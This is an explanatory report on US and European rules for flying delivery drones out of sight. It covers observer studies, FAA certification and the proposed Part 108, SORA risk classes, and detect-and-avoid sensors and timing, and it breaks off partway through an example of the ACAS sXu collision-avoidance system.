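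A drone could escape the worst danger sooner, since it would move 100 feet in about 10 seconds at the rate it climbed or descended in the test. The whole process would then take 29 seconds, during which the plane covers about a mile. Observers failed to see the faster plane at that distance in roughly one run in eight. This estimate assumes the plane is heading straight for a drone directly above the observer. The drone would have more time if it were farther along the plane's path, and less if it were between the plane and the observer.

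The observers' judgement was a bigger problem than their eyesight. The team calculated that if the drone had stayed on its route, 54 of the 336 usable encounters would have been near midair collisions, with the plane coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the drone. The observers saw no need for a manoeuvre in 22 of those 54 cases (41%). When they did call for a climb or descent, near-collisions fell from 32 to 4.

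Errors in judging height probably explain many of the missed cases. In another of Crognale's experiments, 14 people estimated the position of a ScanEagle as it circled at distances of a quarter to three-quarters of a mile and heights of 500 to 1,500 feet. Their distance estimates were about 40% too high on average, and their height estimates were off by about 60%. For a plane at 500 feet, a 60% error in height is 300 feet, three times the vertical gap between the plane and the simulated drone in Kansas.

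The Kansas observers also couldn't see the drone, because it existed only in software. The 41% figure therefore applies more to extended line of sight than to an ordinary Part 107 flight, where the observer can see the drone. Crognale likewise found that people couldn't judge the risk of collision unless both aircraft were in view.

An observer who can see both the drone and the airspace around it may still be unable to monitor both well. Sharp vision covers only about one degree, a patch seven metres wide at 400 metres, and the eyes can take several seconds to refocus. Williams and Gildea considered it extremely unlikely that one person could keep watching a drone and also search properly for other aircraft. They recommended giving the two jobs to different people, but Part 107 lets a single observer do both.

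In other respects, the tests were easier than the real job. The terrain in New Mexico was flat and open, and the observers there knew that another plane would arrive within minutes. On a real delivery route, an observer might wait days for a conflict. In laboratory studies, people usually get worse at visual scanning after 30 to 60 minutes, and Williams and Gildea advised a break of at least ten minutes after each hour.

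It isn't clear how much training would help. Private pilots in Kansas saw the plane at two miles or more in about 65% of their runs, compared with 10% for people with no aviation experience. But two of the three private pilots took part on an overcast day, when planes stood out better against the sky, and nobody with aviation experience was tested with the faster plane. The experiment can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of the weather and the aircraft.

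### What the Washington collision adds

The limits of human sight also affect professional pilots. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) listed among the causes a helicopter route that passed directly beneath the jet's approach path and a heavy workload in the control tower.

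The accident also involved *visual separation*, in which a pilot reports having another aircraft in sight and takes responsibility for avoiding it. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy told Congress that the helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported to the controller that he had the jet in sight. The first time, he had probably picked out the wrong aircraft from several points of light near the horizon. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

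The board concluded that relying on visual separation as a primary way to keep helicopters and airliners apart "introduced unacceptable risk" at the airport. It said the underlying limits were "inherent to human performance" and present wherever pilots use see-and-avoid. It recommended that the FAA train controllers to recognise when visual separation may be too risky.

Only part of this finding applies to drone observers. The Washington crews were flying at night, with other tasks to do and a restricted view. Pilots usually spend about a third of their time looking outside, while an observer on the ground can watch the sky nearly all the time. Two aircraft on a collision course also appear almost motionless to each other's pilots, which makes them hard to notice. An observer standing to one side sees the approaching aircraft move, but an observer directly under the drone loses much of that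 advantage.

The risk of a mistaken report applies more directly to drones. The Washington controller expected the helicopter to stay clear because its crew had said they could see the jet. A remote pilot who hears "traffic in sight, no conflict" from an observer is in a similar position, and in Kansas observers often gave that kind of reassurance wrongly. The collision is a good reason not to treat an observer's report as proof that the drone is safe, but it doesn't show how often observers miss aircraft.

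### What the rule does secure

Despite these results, Williams and Gildea still recommended observers for flights where electronic detection was impractical. They proposed giving each flight a fixed block of airspace and asking observers to warn of any aircraft about to enter it. Observers would then not have to judge whether two distant aircraft would meet, which people do badly.

Observers can also listen for aircraft. The New Mexico participants said they always heard the plane before they saw it, although most of those in Kansas saw it first. Observers can warn the pilot about power lines, guy wires and people walking towards the landing spot. A supervisor indoors cannot see or hear any of these things directly.

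The line-of-sight rule therefore keeps an attentive person near each drone, with only that drone to look after, but it doesn't ensure that this person will spot other aircraft in time. An operator that removes the observer may be able to detect aircraft better than a person can by eye, but it still has to cover the observer's other jobs.

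## Getting permission to fly out of sight

An American delivery company that wants to fly drones without observers needs several FAA approvals. It has to show that its drones will avoid other aircraft and are reliable enough to fly over people, that it is fit to run an air carrier, and that the flights won't significantly harm the environment. The proposed Part 108 would put most of these checks into one set of rules.

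### Waivers under Part 107

Businesses that fly small drones usually begin by applying for a Part 107 waiver. The applicant describes the planned flights and their risks, and explains how it will keep the flights safe without direct sight of the drone. Among other things, applicants must show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

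With only a waiver of section 107.31, an operator still needs observers to watch the drone. To fly without them, the operator also needs a waiver of section 107.33(b), as FreightWaves' *FAA eyes beyond-visual-line-of-sight approvals for 4 major firms* explains. The FAA charges no application fee and has told applicants to allow 90 days.

FAA approvals to fly drones out of sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, as reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. These figures combine Part 107 waivers with other kinds of approval. Only eight companies held delivery certificates by mid-2025, so most of the growth was probably in other work, such as inspecting power lines.

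Some of the flying experience came from BEYOND, an FAA programme in which companies and local governments test advanced drone operations. Participants in its first phase made 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them (69%) out of sight. The inspector general criticised the programme because its participants and missions varied too little, which makes the results harder to apply to other places and types of flight. A second phase will study flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

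Companies can't use an ordinary waiver for paid long-range delivery. Section 107.205, which lists the rules the FAA may waive, bars it from waiving the line-of-sight rule for anyone carrying other people's property for pay. A mining company could get a waiver to fly its own rock samples ten miles, but a courier couldn't get one to carry a customer's parcel along the same route. US law treats the courier as an air carrier, so the FAA has to examine the company as well as the flight.

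### An air-carrier certificate and exemptions

The courier needs a certificate to operate under Part 135, plus economic authority from the Department of Transportation. Every applicant goes through five phases, in which the FAA reviews its manuals, staff and training and then watches it operate. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* lists four kinds of certificate:

- **Single pilot:** only one pilot may fly for the company.
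- **Single pilot in command:** one pilot in command and up to three second pilots.
- **Basic:** up to five pilots and five aircraft.
- **Standard:** no preset limit, although the FAA must approve each type of operation.

A delivery company that wants to serve a whole city therefore needs a standard certificate.

Many Part 135 rules assume that people are on board. The FAA grants exemptions from those that make no sense for a drone, such as the rule that the aircraft must carry its own flight manuals. An exemption from section 91.113(b), the see-and-avoid rule, is much harder to justify because the operator must replace a safety measure that drones still need. In 2023 the FAA asked for public comments on four requests to fly out of sight. Two came from delivery companies, Zipline and UPS Flight Forward (Daleo, *FAA eyes beyond visual line of sight approvals for 4 more firms*). The FAA granted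 all four later that year.

These exemptions come with conditions. In examples from the FAA's nationwide review of drone delivery, operators must:

- choose alternative landing areas before each flight, in places where few people are likely to be, such as farmland or forest;
- keep everyone except participants out of the takeoff, landing and loading areas;
- check official notices for other aviation activity and contact other operators to avoid conflicts;
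- contact the military 24 hours ahead if the area overlaps one of its training routes.

Drones also generally may not fly over crowds, or over schools during school hours. They may cross roads but not fly along them. Within three miles of a public runway, the operator must take extra precautions, such as agreeing on a way to communicate with the airport.

Several of these conditions replace part of an observer's work. For example, restricting access to the launch area reduces the need for someone to watch for people walking under the drone. But the operator can't fence off a customer's garden, so it has to set a safe distance for bystanders there and find another way to check that they keep to it.

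Few companies have completed this process. Wing and UPS did so in 2019, Amazon in August 2020, Zipline in June 2022, and Causey Aviation, which flies for the delivery company Flytrex, in January 2023, according to a letter to Congress from the FAA (2023). In the same letter, the FAA writes that Zipline began working on its certificate during an earlier test programme. That programme ran from 2017 through 2020, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, so Zipline's application took at least a year and a half. Companies rarely publish what the process costs.

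The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven certified drone operators, while the FAA's other total is eight. On either count, the FAA has certified only about one delivery operator a year since 2019.

### Approval of the drone

The FAA normally approves an aircraft's design by issuing a *type certificate*. Delivery companies have mostly relied on section 44807 of the federal transport code, which lets the government exempt a drone from needing a type certificate if the risk is low enough. In its 2023 letter, the FAA said it planned to replace these exemptions with type certificates and expected the change to increase deliveries.

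Standards for crewed aircraft cover things like seats and cockpit windows, so they don't fit a delivery drone well. The FAA decided to certify such drones as a "special class", a category for unusual designs without their own standards, as AVweb's *FAA Issues Package Drone Certification Notice (Corrected)* describes. It has relied heavily on tests in which the drone must fly many hours without a serious failure.

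A test of this kind takes a lot of flying. If failures occur at random, at an average of one every 1,000 hours, the chance of flying T hours without any is e^(−T/1,000). To show with 95% confidence that a drone is at least that reliable, the manufacturer has to fly until this chance falls to 5%:

T = 1,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000 hours

At 12 minutes per delivery, a 3,000-hour test takes about 15,000 flights. One serious failure lengthens the test, and a major design change may mean repeating part of it. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so testing in Arizona provides little evidence of how the drone would perform in icy conditions.

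In September 2022, the Matternet M2, a 29-pound drone that UPS Flight Forward has flown between hospitals, became the first delivery drone to receive a type certificate, after about four years of evaluation. A company that replaces its drone every two or three years can't easily wait that long for each model.

### Environmental review

A certified company needs an environmental review before it can operate in each new area. For the review, it supplies the locations of its hubs, the area it will serve, the number of flights and noise measurements for its drones. The process usually takes six to eight months but can take a year. Between November 2021 and July 2025, the FAA completed more than 20 of these reviews for individual delivery proposals and found no significant impact in any of them.

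That record suggests that the FAA was repeating much of the same analysis each time. It doesn't show that the reviews were unnecessary, because companies design their proposals to pass, for instance by keeping hubs away from homes, and some projects might have done more harm without a review.

In July 2026 the FAA completed the nationwide review, which it can use for most new applications. It covers hubs that make up to 1,150 deliveries a day on average, slightly more than the 1,000 in the largest individual proposal so far. The limit comes from noise. The FAA considers an increase of 1.5 decibels significant if it brings average noise, with extra weight for night flights, to 65 decibels or more. Decibels are logarithmic, so noise levels don't simply add up. Somewhere with an existing level of 63.5 decibels reaches the threshold if drones alone would produce 59.7:

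10 × log₁₀(10^6.35 + 10^5.97) ≈ 65

A hub with 1,150 daily deliveries must be at least 600 feet (180 metres) from homes and other noise-sensitive places. At that distance, the drones' average noise will be below 59.7 decibels. Smaller hubs can be closer.

Some reviews will still be local. The FAA continues to consult wildlife and historic preservation officials case by case until it reaches standing agreements with them. Hubs must also comply with local zoning rules.

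The California Attorney General (2026) objected that the FAA's draft nationwide review did not cover the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries, and asked for a fuller national study plus a separate assessment of each hub. Separate assessments could catch local problems, such as a hub beside dry brushland, but would bring back much of the delay the nationwide review was meant to remove. The FAA kept the single review but provided for further study of applications outside its limits.

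A Part 135 company would need the same environmental approval for a new area even if observers watched every flight, so the review requirement does not come from the line-of-sight rule.

### What Part 108 would require

Companies flying under Part 108 would not need a waiver or exemption. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from designated places with controlled access. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of authorisation, a *permit* for lower-risk operations and a *certificate* for larger or riskier ones. For package delivery they would differ as follows:

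| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Drone weight, including package | Up to 55 lb (25 kg) | Heavier drones allowed |
| Fleet | Up to 100 drones | Larger fleets allowed |
| Population density | Categories 1 to 3 | Categories 4 and 5 as well |
| FAA review | Intended to be quick | Thorough, with closer oversight afterwards |
| Safety management system and training programme | Not required | Required |

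Supply Chain Dive reported the permit limits. Flights over Category 4 and 5 areas would require a certificate, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The largest delivery companies would probably all need certificates. Amazon's MK30 and Zipline's P2 both exceed the permit's weight limit. Wing's smaller drone is light enough, but the company's planned Houston sites could hold up to 1,800 drones in all. A permit would better suit a regional pharmacy chain with a few dozen light drones.

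The proposal's highest weight limit, 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms), is meant for loads such as a large tank of pesticide rather than ordinary parcels. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists it for agricultural permits. According to DRONELIFE, other work has limits of 55 and 110 pounds, depending on the industry and type of authorisation.

#### Population density

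The five categories run from the most sparsely populated areas (Category 1) to the most densely populated (Category 5), and requirements would become stricter as density rises. The FAA would measure density with LandScan USA, a population map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Autonomy Global, 2025). Category 3 includes suburbs, and the FAA expects permit holders to make most of their deliveries to single-family homes and housing developments.

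A common map would make decisions more predictable, because a company could look up a neighbourhood's category before choosing a hub. But a population map can miss a temporary crowd, such as 3,000 people watching fireworks in a park that is normally empty. The proposal therefore includes a separate ban on flights over large open-air gatherings, and operators would need a way to learn about these events.

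#### Drones and operating areas

Instead of requiring traditional airworthiness certificates, Part 108 would have manufacturers test each model against FAA-accepted standards written by industry bodies, set its operating limits and keep the evidence. This could make approval much faster once the standards exist, but a weak test could let the same fault into thousands of drones.

Every operator would still need FAA approval for its operating area. The operator would have to give the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and the takeoff, landing and loading sites, and make sure communications cover the area. The FAA would decide case by case whether a company could fly several drones at once. Legal responsibility would rest mainly with the company, and the flight coordinators who oversee the drones would not need pilot licences.

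#### Reporting

Operators would have to report each drone's total flight hours, as well as:

- unplanned or precautionary landings;
- loss of control or communication;
- malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area;
- failures of automated data services, which would help keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft;
- security breaches, such as unauthorised access to the company's network;
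- property damage above $500.

These reports could reveal problems long before anyone gets hurt. If one model lost its link 40 times in 10,000 flight hours and similar drones lost theirs five times in the same number of hours, the FAA would have good reason to investigate, even if every drone got home. Failures have to be compared per flight hour because a large fleet will have more of them than an equally safe small one. The method also depends on companies reporting honestly and on the FAA having enough staff to read the reports.

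### How the proposal has progressed

The FAA's advisory committee on flying drones out of sight delivered a report of nearly 400 pages in March 2022. In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposed rule and 16 months after publication to issue a final one (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The FAA missed the September 2024 deadline. The White House office that reviews regulations had received a draft but sent it back before President Biden left office, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The office received the draft again in May 2025. A June 2025 executive order called for a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within nine months. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and took comments until 6 October.

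The official online record of the FAA's proposal (2025) lists 1,025,014 comments, but the agency's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reports about 3,100. The larger number may include mass submissions that the FAA did not count separately, and it is a poor measure of how many people wrote detailed objections.

More than half of the 3,100 comments discussed right of way. On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days to take comments on that subject and on the devices that crewed aircraft could use to broadcast their positions. It refused to consider new comments on anything else, including the treatment of existing waivers.

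The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the rule's text was not yet public. The rule was still under review when Congress's December deadline passed. If the FAA publishes it in early 2027 and the agency's estimate of one to two years holds, the first Part 108 deliveries will begin in 2028 or early 2029.

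### What happens to existing waivers

Industry groups want Part 108 but disagree with parts of the plan for adopting it. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone trade association AUVSI, blames the "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" for limiting growth. But companies built their businesses around those permissions. When the FAA released the proposal, they worried about its hardware requirements and how the agency would treat their waivers, Aerospace America reported. On the day of the missed deadline, AUVSI again asked for a clear way to move existing waiver holders to the new rules, according to Ryan.

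Public safety agencies have a different complaint. Day, who writes about public safety drones, objects to ending the current Part 107 waiver system. A small fire department may already have permission to send a drone to emergencies ahead of its crews. Under Part 108, it might have to get a permit, put staff through federal security checks and work within the density categories, with no extra money to pay for it.

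There are good reasons not to keep both individual waivers and Part 108 forever. Two companies could otherwise fly similar drones over the same suburb under different safety requirements, and the FAA would have to keep running both systems. But if the FAA accepts only the manufacturer's evidence under Part 108, an operator that has flown a drone safely for years will have to replace it when the manufacturer has closed or won't pay for new tests.

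The dispute is partly about how much a safe record should count. Fifty thousand uneventful flights are useful evidence about the same drone on similar routes, but much weaker evidence about a new city with more helicopters. The FAA could let operators continue their existing flights for a fixed period and require full compliance when they expand. This would avoid grounding working services, although older drones would remain in use for longer.

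Delivery companies are less likely than Part 107 waiver holders to face an immediate gap in permission, because they can keep flying under Part 135 until Part 108 is ready to use.

### A European example: a small drone over a suburb

European operators that fly out of sight usually apply to their national aviation authority with a risk assessment. The standard method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which JARUS developed. Version 2.5 came out in 2024, and EASA adopted it in 2025. The method estimates the danger to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and uses that estimate, rather than the type of business, to set how much safety evidence the operator must provide.

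Suppose a company wants to deliver medicines over a suburb with a drone like Wing's smaller model. The drone weighs 6 kilograms, is about 1.5 metres across and flies at 26 metres per second. It stays below 120 metres, in uncontrolled airspace away from airports and heliports. The most crowded part of the route has 2,500 people per square kilometre.

**Ground risk.** The *ground risk class* depends on the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below:

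| Highest population density | Drone up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Drone up to 3 m and 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 people per km² | 2 | 3 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 |

The medicine drone is too large and slightly too fast for the smaller group, so it starts in ground risk class 6. The operator can lower this to 5 by showing that buildings shelter most people and that the drone wouldn't break through a roof. The final class depends on the most crowded part of the route, so one detour over a dense town centre could raise it.

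**Air risk.** The *air risk class* runs from ARC-a, where the drone is very unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft, to ARC-d, where encounters are most likely. Low flights in uncontrolled airspace start in ARC-b over the countryside and in ARC-c over urban areas. A suburb counts as urban, so this flight is in ARC-c.

The two classes determine the *Specific Assurance and Integrity Level* (SAIL), from I to VI. A higher level requires more reliable equipment and stronger evidence:

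| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The medicine flights are at SAIL IV. Adding a parachute might reduce the ground risk class to 4, but the air risk would keep the flights at SAIL IV. Evidence that few aircraft use the local airspace might reduce the air risk to ARC-b, but the operator would need both reductions to reach SAIL III.

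SAIL IV corresponds to losing control no more than about once in 10,000 flight hours. For a rough estimate of the risk to people on the ground, suppose each loss of control ends in a crash that would kill anyone outdoors within an area of 65 square metres, a cautious figure for a 6-kilogram drone. At 2,500 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.16 people on average. If buildings protect nine people out of ten, the expected number of deaths is 0.016 per crash, or 1.6 per million flight hours, compared with SORA's target of about one per million.

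### What SAIL IV requires of the people in charge

SORA 2.5 has 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as maintenance, radio links and weather. At SAIL IV, several concern the people who supervise the flights:

| Objective | Strength required | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound operating procedures | High | Flight tests or simulations of emergencies, which an independent body checks |
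| Trained crew | Medium | A written syllabus and records of theory and practical training |
| Good coordination | Medium | Clear division of tasks, training in teamwork and suitable communication equipment |
| Fitness for duty | Medium | Set working and rest hours, with logs |
| Protection from wrong commands | Medium | Tests showing that software keeps the drone within its safe flight limits |
| Recovery from mistakes | Medium | Checklists, training and systems that catch errors |
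| Clear screens and controls | Medium | Trials with realistic demonstrations or simulations |

EASA also has to verify the drone's design at this level.

For the medicine service, an inspector could ask for a simulation in which one drone loses its satellite signal while another reports a low battery. The company would have to show that the supervisor notices both alerts, knows which drone to deal with first and can send the right commands. A training certificate wouldn't prove that the screens work when the supervisor is under pressure. Good results with two drones also wouldn't prove that the same person could supervise ten.

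SORA limits equipment delays more precisely than human ones. In ARC-c, a drone that relies on its pilot to avoid other aircraft must start carrying out a command within three seconds of the pilot giving it. In ASSURE's Kansas tests, pilots took an average of 17 seconds to begin a manoeuvre after an observer recommended one. An operator could therefore meet the three-second limit and still react too late, so operators should time the whole sequence, from the first alert until the drone is out of danger.

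## Keeping clear of other aircraft without a pilot's eyes

An operator that flies without observers relies on detect and avoid to keep its drones away from other aircraft. The process has six steps. Suppose a drone is cruising towards a house when a light plane approaches from ahead:

1. **Detect.** A radio receiver or sensor picks up the plane.
2. **Track.** Software joins successive detections into a path and estimates the plane's speed and direction. It also has to discard birds, lorries and radar echoes from the ground.
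3. **Judge the threat.** Software projects both paths forward to find when the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If the plane is 2,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to the right, and the distance ahead shrinks by 90 metres every second, the plane will pass 300 metres away in about 22 seconds.
4. **Choose a manoeuvre.** Software or a person decides whether the drone should turn, climb, descend or carry on.
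5. **Carry it out.** The drone needs several seconds to change course and build up distance.
6. **Resume the route.** Once the plane has passed, the drone returns to its route without creating a new conflict.

### How much separation is enough

US flight rules leave pilots to judge "well clear" by eye, but software needs specific distances. Klang (2024), in *Evaluation of PANCAS and TASA in Support of UAS Operations*, gives those set by F3442, the main detect-and-avoid standard for small drones. A drone is no longer *well clear* of a crewed aircraft when the two are within 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally and 250 feet (76 metres) vertically at the same time. For a *near midair collision*, the distances are 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as in ASSURE's Kansas tests. A plane that passes 300 feet directly above a drone therefore stays well clear, but the plane in the example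 above would not if it were at about the drone's height.

No system prevents every conflict, so F3442 judges systems by a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system ÷ near-collisions without it, in the same set of encounters

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and 0 means it prevents every near-collision. A similar ratio counts losses of well clear. The limits in the edition that Klang used are stricter for aircraft that broadcast their position, because they are easier to find:

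| Other aircraft | Near-collision ratio | Loss-of-well-clear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position (*cooperative*) | 0.18 or lower | 0.40 or lower |
| Does not broadcast (*non-cooperative*) | 0.30 or lower | 0.50 or lower |

Suppose a manufacturer simulates 10,000 encounters, and 1,000 of them end in near-collisions when the drone does nothing. With the system on, 200 of those still happen, and the system causes 40 new ones by turning the drone into the other aircraft's path. The risk ratio is 240 ÷ 1,000, or 0.24, which is low enough for non-cooperative aircraft but too high for cooperative ones.

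The limits for non-cooperative aircraft are close to what human pilots achieve. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) drew on flights by 137 pilots at a Mississippi flight school, who wore eye-tracking glasses as they overtook other aircraft, crossed their paths or met them head-on. The pilots did not know the real purpose of the flights. The researchers used the results to simulate thousands of encounters between two pilots, each looking out for the other. For most assumed levels of attentiveness, the ratios were in line with the limits of 0.30 and 0.50. A system that only just meets the limits is therefore about as good as ordinary see-and-avoid, which still leaves nearly a third of the near-collisions that would happen if nobody looked.

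A risk ratio also doesn't measure how often drones meet other aircraft. If drones with no avoidance system would have one near-collision in every 100,000 flight hours, a ratio of 0.30 would reduce that to about one in 333,000. A national fleet that flew a million hours a year would still have three near-collisions a year. ASSURE warned that its simulations may need updating as drone traffic grows.

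Manufacturers can't measure these ratios by flight testing alone. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology, explains that cost and safety limit development flights to a few encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart. Under an ASTM guide (2026), manufacturers use flight tests to check their computer models, then calculate the ratios by simulation. The accuracy of the result depends on whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones, such as meeting a helicopter that circles an accident scene instead of flying straight.

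The current edition of the standard from ASTM (2025) uses a "proxy for mid-air collision". According to *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, ASTM will reconsider the risk ratios in the next edition in light of research that includes the Mississippi flights, and will add guidance for one person supervising several drones.

### Ways to find other aircraft

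According to the GAO, most operators with FAA waivers to fly drones out of sight use ADS-B receivers, which pick up the positions that other aircraft broadcast at least once a second. A light receiver on the drone or the ground can detect these broadcasts from a few miles away, but it can't detect aircraft that aren't transmitting. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter, many crop-sprayers stay in airspace where the FAA doesn't require one, and some police and military flights may switch theirs off. Hills can also block the signal, and jamming or false satellite signals can corrupt the broadcast position.

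Within 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) of the largest US airports, the FAA requires most aircraft to broadcast their position by ADS-B, even down to the ground. Receiving these broadcasts is therefore a much stronger safeguard over the suburbs of Dallas than over farmland.

A drone needs a camera, radar or microphones to find non-cooperative aircraft. Ellis and Jennings (2024), in *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*, tested cameras and radar on a helicopter that stood in for a drone, while a training plane and a smaller helicopter flew towards it in 80 planned encounters. Klang tested two microphone systems, one on a small winged drone and one on the ground, as a Cessna approached in California. Klang's employer, SARA, makes both systems.

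| Method | Finds non-cooperative aircraft? | Average distance at first detection | Misses and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B reception | No | A few miles, according to one operator | Misses every aircraft without a working transmitter |
| Camera on the aircraft | Yes | 1,103 m | Missed 2 of 59 aircraft above the horizon and all 18 below it; no false alarms |
| Radar on the aircraft | Yes | 1,990 m | Missed 10 of 49 aircraft; 2,812 false alarms |
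| Microphones on the drone | Yes | 3,160 m | Wind and other noise can interfere |
| Microphones on the ground | Yes | Farther than human observers at a quiet site | Mixed results in a noisy rail yard |
| Radar on the ground | Yes | Depends on the model and site | Works at night, but covers a fixed area |

A delivery drone at 200 feet usually has other aircraft above it, against the sky, where the camera missed only 3%. The camera's failure below the horizon therefore matters less for delivery, but it would be a serious weakness if a crop-sprayer flew below the drone. The manufacturer told Ellis and Jennings that newer software detects aircraft against the ground much better.

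The radar's false alarms came mostly from ground echoes, and its manufacturer blamed several settings. The researchers had also accepted extra false alarms to avoid missing real aircraft, because they could remove them afterwards. A drone in flight would have to remove them immediately. A third sensor, also a radar, had connection problems and unsuitable settings, and its maker asked the researchers not to publish the detailed results.

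Cameras and radar make different kinds of error. The camera's direction errors typically varied by less than one degree, but its distance errors varied by more than 200 metres. The radar's distance errors varied by only 12 metres, but its direction errors varied by about nine degrees, which at two kilometres is more than 300 metres to one side. An error that large can make a safe pass look like a conflict or hide a real one. A drone carrying both could take direction from the camera and distance from the radar.

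Microphones can pick up sound from every direction and don't need daylight, but sound travels slowly. It takes about nine seconds to cover three kilometres, and by then a plane flying at 55 metres per second is half a kilometre from where it made the sound. In Klang's trials, human observers spotted the plane at an average of 2,880 metres, almost as far away as the drone's microphones detected it. But the observers had an unrealistic advantage because they knew roughly when the plane would come and from where.

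Missed aircraft also limit how low a system's risk ratio can go. If a sensor never detects one aircraft in five, the drone will avoid that aircraft only by luck, so the ratio can't fall much below 0.20 unless the other pilot reacts. Under a limit of 0.30, that leaves little room for late detections or poor manoeuvres.

General aviation groups told the GAO that the safest arrangement today is ADS-B reception plus one of these other methods. The additional method would also help if an aircraft's transmitter failed. Drone companies replied that the extra equipment makes a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous if it hits something.

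### How much time a drone has

The distance at which a drone must detect another aircraft depends on how fast the two approach each other and how long each step takes:

detection distance = separation to preserve + closing speed × (processing + decision + manoeuvre time)

A drone flying at 26 metres per second and a plane flying at 64 metres per second close head-on at 90 metres per second. Suppose the drone must keep 600 metres away, roughly the well-clear distance. Its software needs 2 seconds to confirm the detection and choose a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre takes 15 seconds:

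600 + 90 × (2 + 15) = 2,130 metres

If a person takes 10 seconds to approve the manoeuvre, the plane gets 900 metres closer, so the sensor has to detect it at 3,030 metres.

| Who decides, and how the drone avoids the plane | Total time | Detection distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software; 15-second manoeuvre | 17 s | 2,130 m |
| Person approves in 10 s; 15-second manoeuvre | 27 s | 3,030 m |
| Person takes 17 s, as pilots did in ASSURE's Kansas tests; 15-second manoeuvre | 34 s | 3,660 m |
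| Software; 5-second descent | 7 s | 1,230 m |

In the Canadian trials, the camera and the radar both had average ranges below 2,130 metres. The drone's microphones would give enough warning on average, even with a person approving each manoeuvre, but with only about a second to spare.

A sensor's average detection range also overstates how well it can prevent collisions. The radar's first detections were spread fairly evenly between 500 and 3,500 metres, so roughly half came too late for the 15-second manoeuvre. An operator needs a sensor that detects nearly every aircraft at the required distance. *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* recommends choosing one with a theoretical range well beyond that distance, but warns that greater sensitivity can bring more false alarms.

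These figures are the main reason for letting software make the avoidance decision. Ellis and Jennings reached the same conclusion from their camera results. If the camera detects an aircraft at 1,100 metres closing at 85 metres per second, the aircraft arrives in 13 seconds, which is too soon to send the data to a pilot and wait for a decision. They thought even an automatic manoeuvre might be too slow.

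Klang's team also found that human decisions took too long. In January 2024, observers and the pilot decided on each run whether the drone should move. By May, the team had replaced this with a fixed rule that the pilot would send the drone to the other of two waypoints when the microphones detected the plane. This usually increased the separation, but it worked less well when the drone was facing the wrong way, because turning around took 12 seconds.

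Descending can save time because the drone only has to restore the vertical separation. If the drone is at 300 feet and the plane is at 500 feet, descending just over 50 feet puts more than 250 feet between them. At 10 feet per second, that takes about five seconds. Descending also brings the drone closer to cranes and cables, so the software needs data on what is below.

Supervisors can still make avoidance decisions when they have more warning. If a receiver picks up an ADS-B signal from an aircraft three miles (4.8 kilometres) away, and the aircraft and drone are closing head-on at 90 metres per second, the drone has about 47 seconds before it loses well clear. Processing and manoeuvring take 17 seconds, which leaves the supervisor about 30 seconds to decide. At one company the GAO visited, staff in an operations centre watch ADS-B traffic and direct drones away from it. Another company's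 drones detect aircraft by ADS-B and microphones and avoid them automatically.

Supervisors can also act before a conflict develops, for example by holding launches while a medical helicopter works nearby. But an operator shouldn't count on a supervisor to approve a turn in time when a glider appears a kilometre away.

### How ACAS sXu chooses a manoeuvre

Airliners already carry collision-avoidance systems that direct pilots to climb or descend. The FAA has funded a newer family, ACAS X, with versions for different aircraft. *ACAS sXu* is the version for drones of up to 55 pounds, a limit that excludes Amazon's MK30 and Zipline's P2.

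ACAS X relies on tables that engineers calculate before the flight, as *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes. Each table lists a penalty for every possible action in a huge number of situations, which differ in factors such as distance, direction and speed. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and small for an unnecessary manoeuvre. In flight, the software looks up the current situation and chooses the action with the lowest penalty.

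A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 points, a turn costs 20 and a climb costs 30:

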